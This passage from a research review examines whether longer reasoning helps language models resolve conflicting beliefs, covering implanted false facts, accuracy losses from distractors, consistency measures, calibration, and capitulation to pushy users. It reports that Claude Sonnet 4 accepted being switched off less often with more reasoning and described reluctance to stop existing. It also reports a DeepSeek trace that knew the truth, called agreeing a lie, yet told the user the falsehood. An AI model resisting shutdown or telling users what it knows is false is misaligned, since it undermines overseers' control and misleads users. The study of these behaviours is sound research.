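- They used budget forcing to set the exact number of reasoning tokens.

In every case, the researchers also told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other facts the model knew. Longer reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the model answered in line with the false facts. It made little difference even when they showed the model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely.

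In at most 10% of traces, the model started its reasoning with the false claim and ended with the true one, or the reverse. When it switched, it usually moved towards the true claim if the false one contradicted basic knowledge, and towards the false claim if that claim was more plausible. In those few cases, reasoning may have moved the model towards whichever claim fitted better with everything else it had learned.

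### Two temperatures for a cake

One of the implanted falsehoods was that the best temperature for baking a cake is 450°F instead of 350°F. In one trace, Qwen described 350°F as common advice but gave 450°F as the best temperature.

The model had retrieved the competing claim but still didn't reach the truth. It may not have treated the two claims as contradictory, since common advice can differ from best practice. Some of the text that Slocum and colleagues generated for this fact presents 450°F as the temperature professional bakers use. A model trained on such text can readily explain why so many ordinary recipes give a lower temperature.

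So a trace that mentions both claims doesn't necessarily reconcile them. An experimenter could check by asking the same model for a simple sponge recipe in a new conversation. If the recipe gave 350°F, the model's beliefs would still conflict after the reasoning, and if it gave 450°F, its answers would be consistent but false.

### Two laws of gravity

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as in Newton's inverse-square law. The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it what was false in a text stating that law, it correctly identified the law as the error.

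Like Elga and Rayo's witness, the model had different information available for different tasks. It relied on one belief about gravity when solving a problem and the other when criticising a text.

A request to find a falsehood implies that there is one, so the model may just have picked the least plausible claim. But the same request often failed with more plausible falsehoods. For example, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment in 2022 that would have removed abortion protections. A model trained to believe that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48% read a text that repeated this claim. When asked what was false, the model raised a confused point about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

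The gravity model might also have been pretending to believe its training documents when it solved the physics problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs, like others, can be role-play or depend on the context. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by telling a model without the training to pretend that a false fact was true. It often stopped pretending when told to scrutinise its reasoning or when a wrong answer would cause harm, but the trained models mostly kept to the more plausible falsehoods. This is good evidence that models believed falsehoods like the one about the Kansas vote, but weaker evidence for the gravity model, because falsehoods about basic science were the least robust.

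Changing the task sometimes removed contradictions that longer reasoning had not. When the researchers had a model answer a question, criticise its answer and then answer again, it gave up many of the falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge, but fewer of the plausible ones. In some cases it helped to tell the model that a different model had written the answer, as Mercier and Sperber would expect of people.

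These experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, not the Qwen model from the reasoning experiment, so they don't show that criticism would have worked where longer reasoning failed. The next step is to run both methods on one model with the same number of tokens.

### Was there a contradiction to find?

The reasoning experiment tested only six facts on one open-weight model from 2025, Qwen3-32B, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. It also stopped at 1,200 tokens, because the model repeated itself beyond that. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to help Qwen3-32B, but a model that could reason productively for tens of thousands of tokens might do better.

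A larger problem is that the experiment measured whether the model gave up a falsehood, not whether its beliefs were consistent. The training documents stated each false fact and also gave reasons for it. When another model objected that such a narrow vote in Kansas couldn't have changed the law immediately, the trained model attributed the result to high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the invented story. The trained model was right not to give in, because a narrow vote can take effect immediately.

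If training had replaced the old belief with a false one and also supplied explanations for any apparent conflicts, the model could keep the false belief without contradicting itself. Its training data included 40,000 documents that supported the claim.

The follow-up *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) suggests that training a model on a false fact often does remove the old belief. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words it points towards, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when models processed a false fact. These words appeared in an ordinary Qwen3-8B and in models trained on a different false fact, but not in models trained on the false fact they were processing.

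That doesn't rule out a hidden conflict. Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier to detect any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, and it identified most of the falsehoods but not the most plausible ones. The difference might come from the style of the synthetic documents rather than any remaining doubt. The gravity model, at least, could still use the true law for some purposes.

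The models also responded much more to evidence than to argument. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted belief, the models tended to reply that the matter required a nuanced understanding, and kept the belief. But they often gave it up if a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. Similarly, the original model abandoned a correct belief when a search result supported the falsehood. In both cases the model mostly followed the search result, so this isn't good evidence that it weighed the two sides.

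### Would rewarding self-criticism help?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning gives models no incentive to criticise their deeply held beliefs. If so, models might learn to do this if training rewarded it, though the researchers also think the skill may be too niche for future training to encourage.

A related paper, *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026), tests whether models keep track of what the evidence supports over a long interaction. In one task they have to discover a rule, and in the other, diagnose a circuit. They can fail by changing a belief without good reason, by not changing it when they should, or by letting irrelevant information affect it. Prompting helped little, but training that rewarded correct belief states cut failures by 70.9% on average. However, all the evidence in these tasks is in the context, so the training didn't have to teach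 models to search their stored knowledge.

A direct test would start with a model that has many implanted falsehoods, each contradicting something the model still says when asked separately. The experimenter would tell one copy to examine its beliefs on half of these topics and reward it for reaching the truth. A second copy would get the same amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both copies would then examine their beliefs on the other half, with several reasoning budgets.

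The first copy might learn to reject anything that resembled a synthetic document, without finding any contradictions. The experimenter should therefore implant true facts in the same way and penalise the model for abandoning them. This seems feasible, because Slocum and colleagues have already implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model for a different purpose. If the first copy corrected more of the new falsehoods than the second, kept the true facts, and improved with longer reasoning, that would support their explanation. If neither copy improved, the obstacle would more likely be retrieval or the strength of the false beliefs.

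More capable models may notice such conflicts without special training. Sutradhar and Roger expect this for facts supplied in the prompt, because such models have stronger prior beliefs and are better able to examine them, but they only tested models with up to 27 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models, including GPT-4.1, as in smaller ones. Neither study shows how a leading reasoning model of late 2026 would behave.

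## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy or makes answers vary

Longer reasoning made almost no difference to the falsehoods implanted in Qwen3-32B. On some other questions, the model would have answered correctly right away but reasons its way to a wrong answer. If this happens under one framing of a question but not another, reasoning creates a contradiction that wasn't there before.

### Counting two pieces of fruit

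Gema and colleagues designed tasks to show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. In the simplest, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, reads one to five irrelevant statements, and then has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. One version used irrelevant statements about probabilities, and the other used snippets of Python code. Each version had 2,500 questions.

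With little or no reasoning, the models got nearly all the probability version right. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. DeepSeek R1 showed no similar drop when its budget varied. But when the researchers ranked its runs by natural reasoning length, its accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% in the shortest runs to 30% in the longest.

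The irrelevant statements only change the question's framing, since the answer is two either way. In the traces, the models typically got distracted, then considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. So they retrieved the right answer but failed to choose it.

A variant of the task imitated famous puzzles. One question gave a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of *n* people share a birthday, and asked how many rooms there are (one). Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with larger reasoning budgets, and their traces often began by naming the paradox the question resembled. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognise. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B's answers to the disease problem changed once the prompt named the effect under study.

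### Predicting grades and solving logic grids

Another task used real data on students. The models predicted each student's grade from the hours the student spent studying, sleeping and exercising, along with details such as stress level. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate.

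Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this. The examples showed which details mattered, so the model was less likely to switch to a different method as it reasoned for longer. Without them, nothing in the prompt ruled out the idea that stress matters most.

The third task was a set of 200 logic grids, in which the model uses clues to work out, for example, which position the designer is in. The largest had 8 rows and 8 columns, and needed about 6,400 tokens if the model made no mistakes, well within the limit of 16,000. The table shows how performance changed as reasoning got longer:

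| Task | How length varied | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, probability statements | Budget | Fell | Stable | No clear fall |
| Fruit, probability statements | Natural | Fell | Fell slightly | Fell sharply |
| Fruit, Python code | Budget | Fell to about 80% | Rose | No clear change |
| Fruit, Python code | Natural | Fell less | Mixed | No clear change |
| Grades, no examples | Budget | Fell | Mixed | Fell |
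| Logic grids | Budget | Rose, fell, then recovered | Mixed, rose on the largest | Fell |
| Logic grids | Natural | Fell | Fell | Fell most |

Results for the six other models were just as varied. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini predicted grades less accurately with larger reasoning budgets, while Qwen3-32B predicted them more accurately.

On the logic grids, accuracy fell much more consistently with the natural length of a run than with the size of the reasoning budget. In the shortest traces, models worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, they tried one arrangement after another and second-guessed their deductions, especially when trying to resolve a contradiction. As in any comparison by natural length, an early mistake may explain both the length and the wrong answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a similar finding that wrong answers to hard problems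 took 225% more tokens than right ones and involved far more switching between lines of thought.

These traces are some of the clearest cases of models detecting conflicts between their own conclusions. Detecting a conflict didn't resolve it, because the model still had to find out which of its deductions was wrong.

Gema and colleagues were looking for tasks where reasoning does harm, so their results don't show how common such tasks are. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an older collection of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

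### Answers about being switched off

Reasoning length can also change answers that are neither right nor wrong. Gema and colleagues asked models questions such as how they felt about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

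Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop existing, then questioned whether the reluctance was real or simulated. Its answers about being switched off therefore depended on how long it reasoned first. Longer reasoning might have made the answers more carefully considered, or it might have led the model to adopt a role.

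The researchers focused on this task because its trend was clear. Most of their other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends, and o3's answers moved in the opposite direction to Claude's, so the result isn't evidence that reasoning generally makes models express a desire to survive.

### Does this still happen in 2026?

These experiments tested the leading models of 2025. No one seems to have published results from the same tasks with newer models, so the evidence about them comes from other tests.

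*Lost in the Noise* (2026) comes closest, because it uses the same natural-length comparison with and without distractors. Without distractors, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer on two tests and rose on two others. With them, it fell for every model on every test. However, distractors also made the models write more, so confusion could again explain both the length and the mistakes.

Without added distractors, the leading models of 2026 mostly improve with more reasoning or stay the same. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 forecast world events more accurately at each higher effort setting up to "high", but the next setting brought no further gain. On the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), its accuracy stayed between 59.1% and 59.8% at four depths of thinking, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained 2.1 percentage points from a mode that adjusts its own thinking budget. *An Exam for Active Observers*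 (2026) uses visual puzzles that are much easier for people than for models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly 100 times the cost, and Claude Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost.

*SciResearch-Eval* (November 2026), the newest of these tests, had the largest gains. It examines scientific judgement in models that run experiments. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more effort and GPT-6 Astra's scores got about twice as good, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve.

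An improvement on average can hide losses on particular kinds of question. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of commonsense questions with a catch. Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3 points overall, and by 33 points on questions about what a speaker really means. But it lowered the score by 20 points on questions that depend on exactly what a word or phrase applies to. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since comparing many categories will turn up a few large swings.

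Open-weight models still show clear losses at long lengths. Zhou, Ling and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 graduate-level science questions. They also counted how often its answer changed from right to wrong for each time it changed from wrong to right:

| Token budget | Accuracy | Right-to-wrong changes per wrong-to-right change |
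|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | 1.18 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 2.84 |

Most of the benefit came early, and the later loss was small. The model still did much better at 16,000 tokens than at 2,000. But by 16,000 tokens most of its answer changes were mistakes, so a late "wait" is weaker evidence of a correction than an early one.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses. Six open-weight models ended 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the best accuracy they had reached during their reasoning, although most of the later steps changed nothing. These figures exaggerate the loss because the best point was chosen afterwards, and the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

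Longer reasoning can still lower accuracy or make answers vary, but it usually doesn't in leading models. An experimenter could easily test whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would still miscount two pieces of fruit, but would need to check that the higher effort settings actually produce more reasoning.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered mistakes

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these with a standard formula from statistics:

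error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half has an average of 13, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 1, and its mean squared error is 10. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 has no bias, so its mean squared error of 4 comes entirely from variance.

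Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance's share of the error, added up over all questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The first model scores 10% and the second 100%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on probabilities.

In one study, researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question on science, general knowledge, programming and safety tests. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variation between runs rather than consistent bias, was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. The researchers suggest that future AI failures may therefore look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

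Harder questions could cause both longer reasoning and more varied answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and partly address it by comparing runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The equal accuracy matters because it means the longer runs really did vary more. Suppose a model answers a question in 15 short runs and 15 long runs, and gets 3 right in each set. The other 12 short runs all give the same wrong answer, while the other 12 long runs split 6, 3 and 3 among three wrong answers. The long runs are just as accurate as the short ones but agree with one another much less.

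Even if answers vary more when reasoning is longer, the length may not be the cause. Critics have pointed out that a short argument may be able to make only one or two answers to a question plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model.

Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of cause than comparing long and short runs. Larger budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So although a long run is a sign that the answer may not be repeatable, asking for more reasoning doesn't seem to make answers less repeatable, at least on these science questions.

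### Why the share can mislead

A model whose answers vary less can still score higher on error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance. For example, a model with an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, scores 25%. A second model with an error of 0.15, of which 0.075 is variance, scores 50%, even though it makes smaller errors and its answers vary less. Its score is higher because its bias is 75% lower than the first model's, while its variance is only 25% lower.

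Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that this problem is severe on multiple-choice questions. When each response is a single letter, the measure comes to roughly

error-incoherence ≈ runs that differ from the model's most common answer / runs that are wrong

If a model is right in 8 of 9 runs, one run differs from the rest and one is wrong, so it scores 1/1, or 100%. If it gives the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 runs and is right in the other, one run differs and eight are wrong, so it scores 1/8, or 12.5%. Graham and colleagues got these results from the original researchers' code.

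They then recalculated the results for three families of open-weight models using four other measures, such as how often two runs of the same question disagree. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, whereas error-incoherence had risen in two of the three. This undermines the claim that larger models become less coherent on hard questions. It weakens the comparison of long and short runs less, since accuracy there was about equal.

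Other critics object to the name "incoherence". The word ordinarily describes beliefs that don't fit together, but a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores zero on this measure. Hägele and colleagues now stress in their own summary that the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

That leaves a problem for anyone who wants to use the measure to study conflicting beliefs. Consider again the model that is asked ten times whether X is larger than Y, and ten times whether Y is larger than X. Applying the formula to the outcomes considered earlier gives these scores:

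| Outcome | Yes to first question | Yes to second question | Cross-framing consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 8 | 26% | 33% |
| Settles on the truth | 10 | 0 | 100% | Undefined (no errors) |
| Settles on the falsehood | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Defends Yes every time | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Answers scatter | 5 | 5 | 50% | About 95% |

A model that contradicts itself in the same way every time gets the same error-incoherence score as one that is perfectly consistent but wrong. The stable contradiction counts entirely as bias, because each question always gets the same answer. The rise in error-incoherence with reasoning length is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning reconciles beliefs.

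Many contradictions in models' answers seem to be stable across repeated runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including GPT-5.5 at three levels of effort, on moral questions asked in several forms. For the median combination, 90.2% of the variation between forms came from the form itself and 9.8% from random differences between runs. The random share was at most 28% for any combination.

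Graham and colleagues offer a measure that keeps the two apart. They group the answers from all framings into incompatible positions and calculate how spread out they are:

total spread = spread due to framing + spread within each framing

A model's answers can vary between framings, as when it always answers Yes in one and No in another, or within framings, as when it picks Yes or No at random with equal odds in both. In one study, researchers asked 20 factual questions in three framings each, with irrelevant additions such as a threat or the offer of a tip. Each of 16 ordinary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, kept to a single position on at least 17 of the questions. Where answers varied noticeably, mostly in models the researchers had trained on odd or harmful material, the variation was mainly within framings.

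This differs from the result on moral questions, probably because the tasks differ. The offer of a tip gives Claude Fable 5 no reason to change its answer about whether lightning can strike twice, whereas a yes-or-no moral question may have no settled answer. The ordinary models also ran with reasoning off or at low effort. Running the same test at several levels of effort would show directly whether reasoning reduces the variation caused by framing or only the variation within each framing.

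### Averaging several answers

Another way to use more computation is to run the model many times and combine the answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating this as interchangeable with lengthening a single chain of thought, because the two methods fail in different ways.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of graduate-level science questions and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. For example, a model with a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30 has a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 75%. Averaging 4 answers cuts the variance to 0.075 and the error-incoherence to 43%. Averaging 32 cuts the error-incoherence to about 9% and the total error to 0.11, but averaging more answers can't bring the error below the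 0.10 that comes from bias.

Averaging can therefore make answers more repeatable while making a contradiction worse. Suppose the model in the table above, which says Yes 90% of the time to one question and 80% of the time to its reverse, answers each question by a majority vote of five runs. It will then say Yes about 99% of the time to the first question and 94% to the second. The answers become more repeatable, but cross-framing consistency falls from 26% to about 7%, because the vote removes the occasional runs in which the two answers agreed.

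Combining answers across framings works better. In the original 20 runs, 11 answers imply that X is larger (9 to the first question and 2 to the second) and 9 imply that Y is. A vote over all 20 narrowly gives the right answer, and gives the same answer to both questions. But the vote, like the program that adjusted forecasts to make them coherent, settles the conflict outside the model. Someone also has to know which questions are framings of each other.

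### Confidence in wrong answers

One way to choose between a model's conflicting answers is to keep the one it is more confident in. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can harm calibration. In their account, a model commits to an answer in the first few words of its reasoning, and each later word is more likely to fit that answer than to challenge it. The reasoning looks increasingly consistent, so the model's confidence rises whether or not the answer is right.

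They tested this with 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to reach the top of a wall if it slips back every night. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning training, answered with four amounts of reasoning and then rated its confidence. The averages in the third column follow from the accuracy and the gap that they report:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
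|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

On these figures, reasoning halved the model's overconfidence. The gap widened between the second row and the third mainly because accuracy fell, since confidence had almost no room to rise. Without reasoning, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was at least 91%, even assuming it was 100% confident in every correct answer.

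Their claim that calibration first got worse and then better rests on a different statistic, the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the sizes of the gaps. This average can't be smaller than the overall gap, but they report an error of 0.015 for the last row, where the overall gap is 0.245, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. They could score only 574 of 1,368 responses, and they tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B only without reasoning.

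*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, going from the lowest level to the highest raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced calibration error by 5.5 points. On obscure factual questions, the same change hardly improved accuracy and increased calibration error.

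They also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so longer reasoning made both models more confident in wrong answers, though only slightly for Claude.

This fits the case of the film *Puratchikkaaran*, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up release dates only with thinking on.

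Other studies find that reasoning improves calibration. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), models had to find every solution to problems that had more than one. Those that reasoned at length became less confident as the problems got harder, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as they missed more solutions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence tracks accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in other models, although it compares different models. However, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

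Mei and colleagues also gave a finished reasoning trace to a fresh instance and asked it to find flaws and reassess the confidence. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated, especially on the obscure factual questions. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

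## Whether a resolved conflict stays resolved

Reasoning adds text to one context but doesn't change the model's weights, so even if Gemini 2.5 Flash reconciled its two answers about the Ajay River, it would have to do so again in the next conversation.

### Storing an answer or working it out again

A resolved conflict can stay resolved across conversations in two ways. Training can store the resolved answer in the weights, so that the model gives it without having to think, or the model can rederive it in each new run. Rederivation keeps the conflict resolved only if it succeeds every time. If each run independently has a 95% chance of reaching that answer, the chance that 20 runs all reach it is 36% (0.95²⁰).

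Training can make rederivation more reliable. *Beyond Compression* (2026) uses three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and counts a paraphrase as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases of 26% of the problems before post-training, 58% after supervised training and 84% at the final stage. For DSMath-7B, supervised training raised the figure from 5% to 21%, and reinforcement learning then left it at 20%. One success in 16 is a lenient standard, because a model that solves a paraphrase on only 20% of attempts would still pass about 97% of the time.

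Correct answers also seem easier to rederive than wrong ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a reasoning trace off partway and has the model write the rest again. The model reaches its original answer again more often when that answer was correct.

The difference between storing and rederiving matters most when the next answer must be quick. A model that answers the river question correctly only by comparing hemispheres may return to its old answer when a user asks for one word or a low-effort setting skips the thinking. The difference also matters when a later task relies on the answer without asking for it, since nothing prompts the model to work it out. But a stored mistake is harder to correct than one the model might avoid on the next run.

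Even within one conversation, a model may not keep a conclusion it never wrote down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests this with a guessing game in which the model secretly picks a number and answers questions about it while a checker looks for contradictions. Answers last better when they are written down. *CAPE* (2025) reports that keeping earlier questions and answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's context made its later answers more consistent, though not always logically consistent.

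### When a user disputes a correct answer

A written answer can still give way if the user disagrees with it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models on 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, a simulated user objected eight times, with expressions of doubt, social or emotional pressure, or a wrong suggestion, but no new evidence. The last two columns below cover only the questions that the model first got right:

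| Model | Right at first | Right in later rounds, on average | Gave up the right answer at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% |
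| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 78.1% | 91.3% | Not reported |

On a score that gives early rounds more weight, all of the nine models except Claude 4.5 beat GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 did so despite a lower average, presumably because it held out longer. GPT-4o is older and differs from the other models in much besides reasoning, so this comparison can't show that reasoning made them steadier.

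Li and colleagues suggest that some models corrected their mistakes in later rounds, because their later accuracy was higher than their initial accuracy. But the later figures exclude the questions that the models initially got wrong, so the two figures aren't comparable.

In every model, the most common pattern was to give a wrong answer for at least two rounds and then return to the right one. In these cases, the model could still reach the right answer despite the objections. Claude 4.5 often alternated, switching between right and wrong answers at least three times on 94 questions.

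The researchers sorted the failures into five types. Four of them depend on which of the eight kinds of objection came before the change:

| Failure type | Cases | Kinds of objection | Cases per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt, after simple questioning | 338 | 2 | 169 |
| Social conformity | 337 | 3 | 112 |
| Emotional susceptibility | 278 | 2 | 139 |
| Suggestion hijacking (adopting a suggested wrong answer) | 155 | 1 | 155 |
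| Reasoning fatigue | 239 | Any | |

Self-doubt and social conformity account for half of the cases, but they cover five of the eight kinds of objection. Per kind of objection, suggesting a wrong answer was nearly as harmful as simple questioning. The fifth type, reasoning fatigue, is meant to capture reasoning that gets worse in later rounds. But in all nine models, its count equals the number of questions on which the model went back and forth, so it seems to be another name for that pattern rather than evidence of its cause.

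Deferring to a user is sometimes the right choice, because the user may be correct. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a weaker standard, that a model should not defer more often when it is more confident. The results from Li and colleagues just about meet it. Of the answers in the lowest-confidence third, 9.3% changed, compared with 6.2% in the highest-confidence third. But confidence hardly predicted whether an answer was correct (correlation 0.07), so it would be a poor guide to which answers to defend.

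Newer models also give way if the user persists. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a mistaken user who adapted each objection to the previous reply, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false and half assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often the tested model had ended up asserting the false claim or the stereotype itself:

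| Model | False claim, 5 turns | False claim, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 57% | 90% | 17% | 44% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 57% | 88% | 25% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include questions on which the model never stated the truth in the first place. These made up 2–8% of questions for the four commercial models and 37% for both Olmo models. Each conversation also ended the first time the model gave in, so the models had no chance to recover. Models in the earlier study often did recover.

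The two Olmo models have the same design and size but different post-training, and only Think was trained to reason at length. Think was no steadier than the other model on false claims and gave way more often on stereotypes. Accuracy doesn't guarantee steadiness either. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested nine models and found that some were good at making medical diagnoses but poor at sticking to them under pressure.

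### When the trace is right and the answer is wrong

A model can also work out the right answer again and then not give it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) describes a similar test of Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. In one case, the model correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After the user expressed doubt once, the model went through the options in its trace and settled on the same answer, but gave the user a different one.

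With thinking on, the trace still supported the right answer in 50.7% of the cases where the model first gave it up on general-knowledge questions. With thinking off, the figure was 12.8%. The researchers conclude that reasoning creates this gap between trace and answer. Multiplying these shares by how often the model gave way makes reasoning look better:

| Share of questions | Thinking on | Thinking off |
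|---|---|---|
| Gave up the right answer | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| Reasoning still supported the right answer | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Reasoning no longer clearly supported it | 5.9% | 26.2% |

Thinking made mismatches slightly more common but the other kind of failure much rarer, and the pattern was similar on harder exam questions. These results are also some of the best evidence on quick answers. With thinking off, the same model gave up right answers two and a half times as often, so much of its steadiness with thinking on probably came from working the answer out again in each round.

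It isn't clear why the reply sometimes differs from the trace. When the researchers made the model answer immediately after one of these traces, the right letter was its most probable choice 84% of the time and had an average probability of 82%. Some of the mismatches may come from random sampling, which would still pick another letter 18% of the time on average. But the mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a wrong answer, which chance wouldn't explain.

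Rewriting the reply to match the trace didn't help. On the general-knowledge questions, 56% of the rewrites did harm and 13% corrected a mistake. The researchers attribute this to traces written under pressure mentioning both the user's answer and the right one, so the rewritten reply can adopt either. Some traces were also ambiguous. GPT-4o read 100 of the mismatched traces, agreed about the conclusion of 86, and found no clear conclusion in 13.

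Tang and colleagues found the same thing in newer models. Where they could read the reasoning, the trace still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the cases they analysed. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, though they detect metal. Its trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one.

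Training may reduce mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a method that made Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning and answers agree more on questions that came with a relevant fact, but not when a user pressured the model.

### Steadier beliefs with more logical mistakes

Tsujimura and colleagues also tested models' beliefs in conversation, but without objecting to their answers, using multiple-choice questions for which any option is acceptable. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, which increasing model size alone did not, but it also led to more logical mistakes.

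These results are compatible because logical mistakes are only one cause of inconsistency. A model can also switch options because of a bias, such as a preference for whichever comes first. In a hypothetical example, a model is inconsistent in 40 of 100 conversations, 30 because of bias and 10 because of faulty logic. After training, bias causes 5 inconsistencies and faulty logic causes 20, so logical mistakes have doubled but the total has fallen to 25.

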